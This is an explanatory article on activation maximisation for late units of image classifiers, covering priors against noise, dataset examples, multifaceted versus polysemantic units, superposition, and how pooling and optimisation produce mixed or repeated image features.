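# Multifaceted and polysemantic feature visualisations of late convolutional units

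## Late units and the images made to activate them

Activation maximisation is a method for studying what a trained neural network responds to. A program starts from an image and changes it step by step, keeping the network fixed, so that one chosen unit in the network responds more strongly. Researchers treat the resulting optimised image as evidence of what the unit detects.

Images made to activate a unit can be hard to interpret when the unit is near the output of an image classifier. One example is the output unit for "bell pepper" in a network trained on ImageNet, which has some 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The bell pepper class contains red, green and orange peppers, whole and cut open, alone and in groups. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune pointed out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) that an ordinary optimisation run on this unit pulls the image towards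 a red pepper and a green one at the same time. In a later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), they wrote that pieces of pepper can also be scattered across the image with no whole pepper among them.

An image containing several peppers may mean that the unit detects whole peppers by combining parts found in earlier layers, and that the procedure drew more than one. Or the unit may add up any features that distinguish pepper photographs from the other 999 classes, such as shiny green skin, without requiring a whole pepper. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing where the unit is in the network and how the image was made.

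### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. In CaffeNet, a close variant of the 2012 network AlexNet, the grid measures 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers in total. The first layer slides small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it, and a rectifier turns negative sums into zero. Each filter produces a map of responses, called a channel, and the filters of the next layer take all these maps as input. Between some layers the maps shrink, either because the filters skip positions (strided convolution) or because a pooling step keeps one value for each small neighbourhood. After several layers, a single value depends on a large part of the image.

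A "unit" is either a channel of a convolutional layer or a neuron of a fully connected layer, where each neuron takes input from every value in the layer below. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) examined an AlexNet-type network. Its first layer contained edge and colour filters, and its fourth and fifth convolutional layers contained units that respond to text, flowers, fruit and faces. ImageNet has no face class, so the network evidently learned to detect faces because doing so helps it recognise other classes.

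Late units are those in the last convolutional block, in the fully connected hidden layers and in the output layer. The output layer holds one class unit per class. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the values of the layer just below it, whose members are the penultimate units. The class unit for class k then computes

zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼhⱼ + bₖ

where the weights w can be positive or negative and b is a constant. This value is the class logit. A softmax function afterwards converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one, but most work on optimised images uses the logit, for reasons that bear on what the images can show.

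Most of the examples in this literature come from AlexNet and CaffeNet, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and ResNet-50. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, the last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions. It is followed by two fully connected hidden layers, fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 units each, and by fc8, which has 1,000 class units. The penultimate units are therefore those of fc7, and a conv5 channel can influence a class only through both hidden layers. InceptionV1 has no fully connected hidden layers. Its last convolutional blocks, mixed5a and mixed5b, apply filters of several sizes in parallel. The network then averages each channel over all positions and passes the averages to a single fully connected layer. ResNet-50 ends in the same way, with 2,048 channels averaged to 2,048 numbers. In both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, averaging turns each channel of the last block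 into a penultimate unit, after which the position in the image where the channel responded no longer affects the class logit.

### The objective and one run

In its usual form the method looks for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the chosen unit's activation for image x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as x looks less like a natural image. A "prior" is any such penalty or other device with the same purpose.

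For a class unit, a(x) is the class logit. A convolutional channel responds at every position, so a(x) must be defined either at a single position or over the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses the whole channel for most of its images. The objective can also use any other quantity with a usable gradient. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) replaces a(x) with the sum of several units, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the similarity between a layer's activations and a chosen direction.

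Suppose the target is the bell pepper unit of CaffeNet. The run begins with an image of random pixel values. A forward pass through the network gives the unit's activation, probably a low one. A backward pass then gives, for each of the 154,587 numbers in the image, the derivative of that activation: how much it would rise if this one value rose slightly. Training relies on the same backpropagation, with the difference that training adjusts the weights and here only the image changes. Each step moves the image a little along the gradient and a little away from whatever the prior penalises:

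xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

Researchers choose the step sizes ε₁ and ε₂ by trial and error. Many implementations replace the last term with a direct operation on the image, such as a slight blur after every step. Yosinski and colleagues preferred this version because it allows operations that are not the gradient of any penalty. One of their operations zeroes all pixels that contribute little to the activation.

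The loop stops when the activation reaches a threshold, when it has almost stopped rising, or after a fixed number of steps. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps for the class units of MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2. Neither number guarantees the best possible image, because the activation is a highly irregular function of the pixels and gradient steps reach a local peak at best.

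### Noise, and the priors that suppress it

Without R, the procedure produces noise. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes an example for the bell pepper unit. The final image activates the unit strongly and CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but no human could recognise one in it. The image consists of high frequencies, meaning colour changes from one pixel to the next.

Part of the explanation is that natural photographs make up a tiny share of possible images, and a(x) alone does nothing to keep the search near them. This does not explain why the result is fine-grained. Olah and colleagues point to strided convolutions and pooling, each of which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient on the backward pass. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively attribute the fine detail to the network's weights. In their measurements, the five first-layer filters for the coarsest edges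 had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges 5.4. A second-layer unit that draws on both would need larger weights on the fine filters to make up for their weak signals. The backward pass multiplies by those same weights, so the gradient would be larger for fine changes than for coarse ones. Olah and colleagues concede that nobody fully understands the patterns.

Olah and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. One of these, frequency penalties, targets the noise directly. Total variation, the most common such penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle heavily and smooth areas lightly. Blurring the image at every step works in much the same way, because a blur weakens higher-frequency components more. Frequency penalties also weaken genuine edges.

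A less direct method is to make the image robust to transformations. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, and the step must raise the unit's activation on this altered version. Olah and colleagues shift by up to 16 pixels, scale by up to 5 per cent, rotate by up to 5 degrees and then shift again by up to 8 pixels. Over many steps, this favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes, such as an eye or a patch of fur, over those that work only when exactly aligned with the pixel grid. The benefit depends on which other methods are used. In the 2016 experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, random shifts brought no visible improvement over total variation alone. Both methods are still used; *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines them with a penalty on large pixel values.

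A change of variables can also act as a prior. Olah and colleagues adjust the image's Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a sum of waves, instead of its pixels. They first rescale the coefficients so that all frequencies have equal energy. They could not determine whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which maximum it reaches. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) goes further by fixing the strength of every wave at that of a typical image and changing only the phases, which are the waves' positions.

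Learned priors, the strongest family, replace rules of thumb with a model of real images. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey, a generator network G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its training taught it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their fc6 activations. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels:

h* = argmaxₕ [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

Only pictures that G can draw are now candidates, and one small change to the code alters many pixels together. This greatly improves the colours and overall structure. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, combine two kinds of image generator, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model, and modify the code directly instead of searching step by step for each image. With all these methods, it is hard to tell whether a feature of the picture comes from the unit or the generator.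 If the picture contains a complete pepper with a stalk, for example, the generator may have added the stalk. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, call this the key weakness of generative priors compared with the older methods. It is a serious problem for judging whether a unit detects whole objects.

Stronger priors therefore buy realism with some loss of certainty about the source of what one sees. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the balance between natural-looking and strongly activating images a mathematical form. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images. Of all the distributions whose average activation reaches a required level, the one closest to p is

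q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

where β increases with the level required. ("Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.) The most probable image under q is the one that maximises a(x) + (1/β) log p(x). That is the objective of activation maximisation again, with R(x) = −(1/β) log p(x). Blurring and total variation are rough substitutes for this ideal penalty. And even with the ideal penalty a run would return one image, the peak of q, and leave out the rest of the distribution. For a unit that responds to red peppers, green peppers and sliced peppers, the rest is a good deal. Methods that show one facet at a time, a facet being one visibly different kind of image that activates the unit, try to recover some of it.

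### Dataset examples

Researchers can also study a unit with real photographs. They run the network over a large set of images, record the unit's activation for each and keep the highest scorers, often the top nine. These dataset examples are natural images, and they are as varied as the dataset. Sampling across the whole range of activations also shows what excites the unit slightly, whereas an optimised image normally shows only what excites it most.

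Photographs that activate a unit do not show which of their contents causes the activation. If a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch, and if birds usually sit on branches, a hundred more photographs may not help. An optimised image that contains feathers and no wood is better evidence, because the search selects for features that raise the activation, not for features that merely accompany them. This advantage holds with weak priors but is partly lost with strong ones, which favour whatever usually occurs together.

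The nine training images that activate a unit most strongly can also give too narrow a view of what it responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a conv5 unit whose top nine images all contained dog faces. When they put a live camera image through the network, the unit also responded to flowers on a blanket, and its optimised images showed traces of flowers, which were absent from the top nine. Photographs can in turn correct a misleading impression from optimised images, so it is sensible to collect both for every unit. How far to trust optimised images when the two disagree is a separate question.

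### Early history, 2009 to 2017

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method of optimising an image to activate a unit. They applied it to belief nets and denoising autoencoders, which learn without labels, and held the image's norm (its overall size) constant instead of subtracting a penalty. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural patches of 12 by 12, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. Patches of 20 by 20 pixels did not show this agreement, an early sign that one image might not be enough. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the class units of an ImageNet classifier, starting from a blank image and penalising large pixel values. Their caption notes that different aspects of a class appear in a single image, so even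 these early class images were mixtures. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues combined four priors, choosing the settings from 300 random trials. In 2017, Olah and colleagues published pictures of every channel in InceptionV1.

Much of this early work used AlexNet-type networks or InceptionV1, and its methods have not worked well on later networks. Görgün and colleagues found that both the Fourier method and MACO fill the image with repeated motifs on ResNet-50 and on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their method adjusts the image until the activations in selected layers have the same distribution as they do for a set of real photographs, rather than maximising a unit's activation. For a class unit, these photographs are random members of the class. The resulting images are easier to recognise, although the method still fails on complex spatial arrangements.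 Because the method uses dataset examples from the start, its images cannot serve as an independent check on those examples.

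## Several facets of one concept, or several unrelated concepts

The bell pepper images mix red and green peppers, which belong to the same class, so a unit that responds to both may still detect whole peppers. Other units produce images that mix things from different classes. For example, one unit of InceptionV1 responds to cats and to the fronts of cars, so it cannot be a detector for any one kind of object.

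### Multifaceted and polysemantic units

One can classify a unit by looking at the natural images that raise its activation above a chosen threshold. If these images fall into several visibly different kinds, the unit is multifaceted when all the kinds are instances of one concept, and polysemantic when they belong to several concepts with no evident common meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which is about language models, contrasts a unit for cutlery (knives, forks and spoons) with a unit for dice and poetry.

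Whether a unit appears to detect one concept or several unrelated ones can depend on the activation threshold used to select images. The conv5 unit in which Yosinski and colleagues found responses to both dog faces and flowers looks like a dog-face detector at a high threshold and polysemantic at a lower one. But a very low threshold can make a unit that detects one concept look polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues found that CaffeNet's ostrich class unit also responded strongly to leopards and lizards in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. Only about 50 of those photographs show ostriches, so any threshold that selects many more than 50 must also include photographs of other things.

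Some papers use the two terms with overlapping meanings. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses "multi-faceted" for any unit that responds to images from a range of classes, whether or not the classes have anything in common.

A unit that detects one broad concept is easy to mistake for a multifaceted or polysemantic one. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1. Its optimised image contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of optimised images included some with no eyes and mostly fur. The dataset examples also fitted a fur detector, and one was a spoon with a texture and colour close to those of dog fur. One texture accounts for all of these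 photographs, although a list of the objects in them, dogs and a spoon, would suggest a polysemantic unit. A multifaceted unit, by contrast, responds to different cues in different images, and no single cue need be present in all of them.

### Superposition is a property of a layer

Many discussions of polysemantic units also mention superposition, which is a claim about a whole layer. Suppose that a layer has m units and represents d features of the image, such as "cat face" or "car front". In the usual model, each feature i has a direction wᵢ, a list of m numbers that gives its effect on every unit. The activations of the layer are then

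h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, define superposition as the case in which d is greater than m. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features must overlap, and an attempt to read off one of them picks up a little of the others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength t, measuring the activations along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A rectifier sets the two negative values to zero, which gives the exact strengths of all three features. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as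 for an image with none of them.

So the arrangement works well only when features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

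If a layer represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must respond to two or more of them. That unit may be multifaceted rather than polysemantic, for example if it responds to the front and rear views of a car.

A layer can contain polysemantic units without being in superposition. For example, suppose a layer has one unit for cat faces and one for car fronts, and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees. One unit now responds equally to cat faces and car fronts, while the other rises for one and falls for the other. The layer still has only two features, their directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation recovers each feature without loss. Rectifiers make such a rotation less likely because they act on each unit separately, which encourages features to align with units during training. Elhage and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee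 alignment.

Polysemantic units can also arise by chance, even when a layer has enough units for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe such models, which Lecomte and colleagues studied in 2024. The random initial weights sometimes favoured the same unit for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations then kept those features in that unit.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic units of a trained network. Pictures of a single unit cannot provide this measurement because they show neither how many features the layer represents nor the angles between them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also treats overlapping directions as one cause of polysemanticity among several.

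### Balls, cats with cars, and groceries

Unit 9 of mixed5a in InceptionV1 responds to balls. *Feature Visualization* optimised several images for it at once, with a diversity term in the objective that rewarded differences between them, and obtained balls of several types. "Ball" covers them all, so the unit is not polysemantic, but it is harder to tell whether it is multifaceted or responds to one broad cue, such as a round outline. The diversity term did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls, and it can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, because they make the images differ.

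The best-known polysemantic unit in an image classifier is unit 55 of mixed4e, usually written 4e:55. Its layer comes just before mixed5a, so it is slightly earlier than the late units. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* described it as a strange mixture of two types of animal face with car bodies. Olah and colleagues later listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cat faces and cat legs both belong to the concept of a cat, so the unit is polysemantic only because it also responds to cars.

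Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit responds to something cats and cars share, because the optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. One possible shared pattern is layout, since a car has two headlights above a grille much as a cat has two eyes above a mouth. But if that layout were enough to raise the activation, optimisation would probably not have added whiskers in one place and polished metal in another. This is good evidence that a shared pattern is not the sole cause. Such a pattern could still contribute a little alongside the whiskers and the metal, although the cat legs would need a separate explanation.

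The last block has similar mixtures. In the same layer as the ball unit, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a unit that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats.

The grocery store class unit of CaffeNet has facets that look even less alike than cats and cars. Nguyen and colleagues started optimisation from different clusters of training photographs and obtained images of rows of coloured produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from a car park. The network classified one image of produce as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" in second place both times.

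The grocery store unit is multifaceted because of its training data. Some photographs in the class show only rows of apples or artichokes. ImageNet's labellers grouped these with shopfronts, so training pushed the network to raise the same class logit for both. The two kinds of image count as one concept because they share a label, not because they look alike.

### The "something underwater" unit

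The hardest case is a hidden unit in CaffeNet's fc6 layer. Nguyen and colleagues' visualisation of it looks like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activate the unit most strongly include turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks.

They offered two explanations, which could both be true. The starting clusters may have been impure, each containing several kinds of underwater photograph. In that case, more clusters or a different objective might have produced separate images for turtles, divers, whales and sharks. The unit may also really combine several concepts, or represent an abstract one such as "something underwater". A hidden unit contributes to many classes, and a signal that the scene is under water could help with several of them. Training requires only the units in the output layer to respond to one class each.

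Their further experiments suggest that impure clusters are not the whole explanation. They took the 1,000 validation images that activated the unit most strongly and sorted them into ten clusters. Some of these clusters contained human faces or vehicles but no turtles or divers. When the optimisation started from the average of such a cluster, it still produced something like a turtle wearing goggles. The mixture therefore does not depend on a mixed starting point. It could still depend on the optimisation procedure, if runs from different starting points all converge on one strong peak in the activation.

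The label "something underwater" also fits the larger set of images poorly, since that set included bells, human faces and trucks. These may be weak responses that a higher threshold would exclude, or they may have something in common with the turtles that the label doesn't describe.

To find out, Nguyen and colleagues used two methods that trace a unit's activation back to the pixels of a real photograph. Deconvolution projects the activation backwards through the layers, but its results were too noisy to show which parts of the photographs mattered. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the activation among the pixels by passing shares of it back one layer at a time. Its heat maps highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels.

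The outlines suggested another hypothesis, that the unit responds to a rounded shape that vaguely resembles goggles and appears at different sizes in most of the photographs. If so, it detects a simple shape and is neither multifaceted nor polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues also considered that the unit might be one small part of a code distributed over many units, with no clear meaning of its own. They concluded that its function was unclear.

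The heat maps could not settle the question because they show which part of an image activates a unit, but not which property of that part the unit responds to. A unit whose heat map highlights a turtle's outline could be detecting turtles, underwater scenes or round outlines. Artificial test images would be more informative. Drawings of plain circles should activate a goggles unit but not an underwater unit, and a photograph of a reef without round objects should activate only the underwater unit. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors in earlier layers this way, using drawn curves of different orientations and curvatures.

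### Do related concepts belong to the network or to human vocabulary?

We can test whether a unit responds to both cats and cars by examining the network, but whether cats and cars are "unrelated" seems to depend on human judgement. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls the distinction between faceted and polysemantic units "currently a subjective definition". At least three criteria could make the distinction less subjective.

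One criterion is whether the images share a concept that people can name. Most authors use it, but it is too generous, because people find themes easily. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that scored highest on random directions (arbitrary combinations of units) and found coherent patterns about as often as for trained units. *Feature Visualization* reports that, for images, random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single units. The criterion is also too strict, because a network may use a property for which people have no word. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might learn before any chemist discovers it.

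The problem remains with automatic labelling. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) proposes several labels for each unit of a ResNet-50 and compares them using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. If their similarity exceeds 0.81, the procedure keeps only the top one. This makes the boundary precise, but the similarities still come from human descriptions of images, and the result depends on the choice of labels. For one unit, the procedure found polka dots and metal textures, which sound unrelated, but its output also described both as mainly black and white.

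Another criterion is closeness in the network's own representation. One records a layer's activations for every image and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses this to measure the diversity D of a concept:

D = 1 − (1/M) Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, v)

Here a₁ to a_M are the activations for M images of the concept, with each value reduced to on or off, and v is the concept's direction in the layer. D is close to zero if the activations all point the same way and grows as they spread out. The spread is a matter of degree, and the paper notes that clustering in this space cannot determine the number of facets. K-means, which Nguyen and colleagues used, always returns the number of clusters requested, in their case ten. The result also depends on the layer, because training pulls images with the same label together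 in the last layers even if earlier layers keep them far apart.

The remaining criterion is shared downstream use. Olah and colleagues call a later unit that relies on an earlier one a client of the earlier unit. The clients of curve detectors, for example, include units for circles and spirals. Under this criterion, a mixed unit represents one concept if all its clients use its different kinds of image in the same way. It represents two if some clients use it to detect cats and others use it to detect cars, relying on other units to tell which is present. This criterion comes closest to a fact about the network's computation, but it still depends on human vocabulary because someone has to say what the clients detect.

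The three criteria give different answers for the four units. In the table, "probably" marks an inference from the images, not a measurement.

| Unit | Is there a common name? | Are the images close in the network's representation? | Is the later use the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls (mixed5a:9) | Yes | Probably | Only in part: later layers must still tell a golf ball from a tennis ball |
| Cats and cars (4e:55) | No | Probably not | Probably not |
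| Grocery store (class unit) | Yes | Probably not for produce and shopfronts, except near the output | Yes, but trivially |
| Turtle and diver (fc6) | Yes for the top 15 images, not for the top 1,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearest disagreement concerns the grocery store unit, which has a name and a single use, although the network gave some of its produce images higher scores for fruit classes. Its single use is also uninformative, because a class unit's value serves only as the score for one class. The single-use criterion would therefore count any class unit as having one concept, including an ostrich unit that responds to lizards. The criterion means more for hidden units, but it is laborious to apply. The turtle-and-diver unit, for example, feeds all 4,096 units of fc7, and "something underwater" would be the right description if the classes whose scores it ultimately raises were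 mostly marine.

The criteria probably agree for 4e:55, which makes it a good example, but whether it is polysemantic still depends on what counts as a feature. If any function of the image can be a feature, "cat or car" is one, and the unit responds to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature without reference to human concepts, as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but it turns the claim that 4e:55 is polysemantic into a prediction that larger networks will have separate units for cats and for cars.

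## Why one image mixes several things

An optimised image may mix several things because the unit responds to several things, or because the optimisation combined them when any one would have activated the unit just as well. The network's weights help separate these causes because the optimisation doesn't change them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used the weights to trace two mixed responses in InceptionV1. Both arise in its middle layers, a little before the late units.

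### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units that respond to parts of dogs. Some of them form two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, negative weights connect the two pathways, so evidence for a left-facing head lowers the activation of the units for right-facing heads, and vice versa. In the layer after these pathways, units with positive weights from both respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

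The weights also specify where each part should be. Units for a head with a neck, for example, have positive weights from a head detector only on the side where the head belongs. Where the pathways join, the positive weights for the two orientations extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout can fall on the same point in both cases. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the weights flip from one orientation to the other.

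Training could have produced a much simpler unit that added up eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement and still responded to dogs in every pose. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found the more elaborate solution. They also found more direct connections, which carry information about parts of the head to the later units without passing through the two pathways, so the simple solution may operate alongside the elaborate one. They planned to test their account by editing the weights and checking whether the responses changed as predicted.

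The unit that joins the two pathways is multifaceted, and its optimised image shows a dog's head with impossible geometry. This seems odd because left-facing and right-facing heads in the same place should suppress each other. One possible explanation is that the joining step puts the positive weights for the two orientations on either side of a shared snout, so an image with one snout in the middle and part of a head on each side can match both. The direct connections may also increase the unit's activation for extra eyes and fur, however they are arranged. Both explanations are guesses from the weights, but under either one, the strange image would result from both the unit and the optimisation procedure.

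### A car feature in units that mainly detect dogs

Unit 447 of mixed4c detects cars. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) presents a separate optimised image for each position in this unit's grid of weights. Each image shows the combination of earlier features that excites the unit at that position. Windows appear in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones, so the unit combines parts in roughly the arrangement they have on a real car.

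The network passes the car feature to several units in the next layer, mixed4d, that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car detector. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs. They attribute the mixing to superposition, but their evidence here is the weights around one car detector, and mixed units can also arise without superposition. Sharing units in this way would leave more of them for other features, and a later layer could still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs seldom occurred together.

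Activation maximisation does not account for how often things occur together unless its prior does. If a unit responds to dog snouts and to cars, a run can raise its activation by drawing a snout in one place and a car in another. The training photographs hardly ever contained this combination, so training did little to shape how the network responds to it. The image is therefore good evidence that both things activate the unit, but poor evidence that the network uses the unit to detect them together.

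### An objective that names no facet

In a run for the bell pepper unit, neither the class logit nor the prior specifies the colour, viewpoint or number of peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that different areas of the image may therefore become fragments of different facets.

One image can mix several things because the gradient at each step depends on the current image. If the starting image happens to be slightly red in one corner and slightly green in another, making the first corner redder may raise the logit, and so may making the second greener. Optimisation pushes the two corners to match only if the network responds less to a mismatch or the prior penalises it. Total variation compares only neighbouring pixels, so at ordinary strength it does little to make opposite corners match.

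The same process can repeat a single facet many times. Nguyen and colleagues note that each step towards a stronger "ostrich" response both intensifies the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones, often as extra heads. The gradient combines these two changes, and they can't be separated within it. For the "beacon" class, a typical training photograph shows one lighthouse, while the optimised images show several lighthouses or patches of them.

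Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by changing only the procedure. They had noticed that very strong smoothing produced a blurry image of one centred object, so they began with strong smoothing, relaxed it in stages, and concentrated later updates on the centre of the image. The new images had far fewer duplicated fragments, although some still contained more than one object. The class units had not changed, so many of the duplicates must have depended on how the image was made.

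### Why pooling rewards repetition

Pooling gives a further reason for repeated fragments. Let a₁ to a_N be the activations of one channel at N positions. If the network averages them, the result and its derivative are

A = (1/N) Σₚ aₚ,  ∂A/∂aₚ = 1/N

If the network averages a unit's activations over all positions, the derivative of the average is the same at every position, so an increase anywhere counts equally. If the network takes the maximum instead, the derivative is 1 at the position with the highest activation and 0 everywhere else. Adding a second dog's face to an empty area raises the average, but it raises the maximum only if the new face produces a stronger response than the first.

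*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses this difference to explain why networks trained with average pooling are better at finding the full extent of an object. Low activations lower an average, so it is highest when every distinctive part of the object produces a response, whereas one strong response is enough for a high maximum. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) adds that average pooling may also extend the response to background that often accompanies the object. Both papers are about training, where the weights change, but the argument should also apply to optimised images because the derivatives are the same when the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

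InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 average each channel of their last convolutional layer over all positions, so repeating a pattern raises a class logit whenever the pattern activates channels with positive weights for that class. Optimising a whole channel in an earlier layer may also favour repetition, even though the next layer does not average that channel.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that, from about mixed4c, it often helps to optimise the channel at a single position instead. Copies of an object then have no effect on the activation being optimised if they lie outside the area that can affect this position. Comparing the two kinds of image is a simple way to check whether a mixture comes from adding up activations across positions. The comparison is less informative in the last layers, where the area that affects a single position can cover most of the image and contain several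 objects.

Average pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because repeated ostrich heads also appear in images for CaffeNet, which does not average its last convolutional layer. Its fully connected layers combine signals from all positions, so several ostrich heads can contribute to one logit. Random shifts may add to the effect. Nguyen and colleagues used a 272 by 272 pixel canvas and optimised a randomly placed 227 by 227 pixel window at each step. An image with ostrich heads all over the canvas will score well wherever the window falls.

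### A constructed example with four regions

A constructed example shows how the same two facets can lead to different images. Suppose an image has four regions, each containing either a front or a rear view of a car. Let F be the number of front views and R the number of rear views. We can compare three rules that a car unit might follow.

Under the first rule, the unit computes F + R, so every arrangement of four front or rear views scores 4. A mixture scores no higher than four views of one kind, but it is still the likely outcome. If each region independently becomes a front or rear view with equal probability, 14 of the 16 possible arrangements contain both.

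Under the second rule, the unit computes √F + √R, so each further copy of a view adds less than the one before. Four front views score 2. Two front and two rear views score 2.83, the highest possible score for four views, so the best image is a mixture. The unit still responds to a front view alone.

The third rule, F + R − FR/2, includes inhibition between the views, as in the dog-head circuit. Four front views score 4, while two of each score 2. Changing one region of the mixed image from rear to front raises the score to 2.5, and changing the other raises it to 4, so a search that replaces whole regions ends with a single view. But a real run has to repaint each region gradually. If a half-repainted region scores lower than either view, the run may stop at a mixture even though a single view would score higher.

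All three rules describe a unit that responds to either view. But a mixed image would also score highest for a unit that responds only when both are present, such as one that computes the smaller of F and R. For this unit, an image with two of each view scores 2, and an image with four front views scores 0. A mixed image alone therefore cannot show whether a unit responds to either of two things or only to both together.

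### Presenting each part alone

The way to find out is to present each part alone and measure the response. In the constructed example, this means leaving the other regions empty:

| Rule | Four fronts | Two of each | One front | One rear | One of each | Two fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F + R | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| √F + √R | 2 | 2.83 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| F + R − FR/2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
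| Smaller of F and R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A single front or rear view activates the unit under the first three rules but not the last. The column for one front and one rear view shows whether the views inhibit each other, and the column for two front views shows whether repeated views have a diminishing effect.

An image with two copies of the same part is also a necessary control. Many units have a negative constant in their sum, so a weak input leaves them at zero. Suppose a unit computes F + R − 1.5, where F and R are the numbers of front and rear views in the image, and sets negative results to zero. One view of either kind scores 0, while any two views score 0.5, even if both are front views. Without the control, the unit would seem to require both a front and a rear view.

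For a real unit, one could cut each part out of the optimised image and place it alone on a plain background, keeping its size and position. A plain background is itself an unusual input, so it helps to measure the response to the background alone and to repeat the test on several others. Photographs that contain only one of the parts provide a second check. For instance, if a photograph of a cat with no car strongly activates unit 4e:55, that unit does not require both a cat and a car.

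Olah and colleagues propose a more controlled test for dog heads, rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles. A unit that combines the two pathways should respond to either a left-facing or a right-facing head shown alone. One could also mirror a photograph of a left-facing head, which should move the response from the left-facing unit to the right-facing one and leave the combined unit's response about the same. Olah and colleagues describe a similar test for curve detectors, in which they rotated images that activated one detector and recorded how the others responded.

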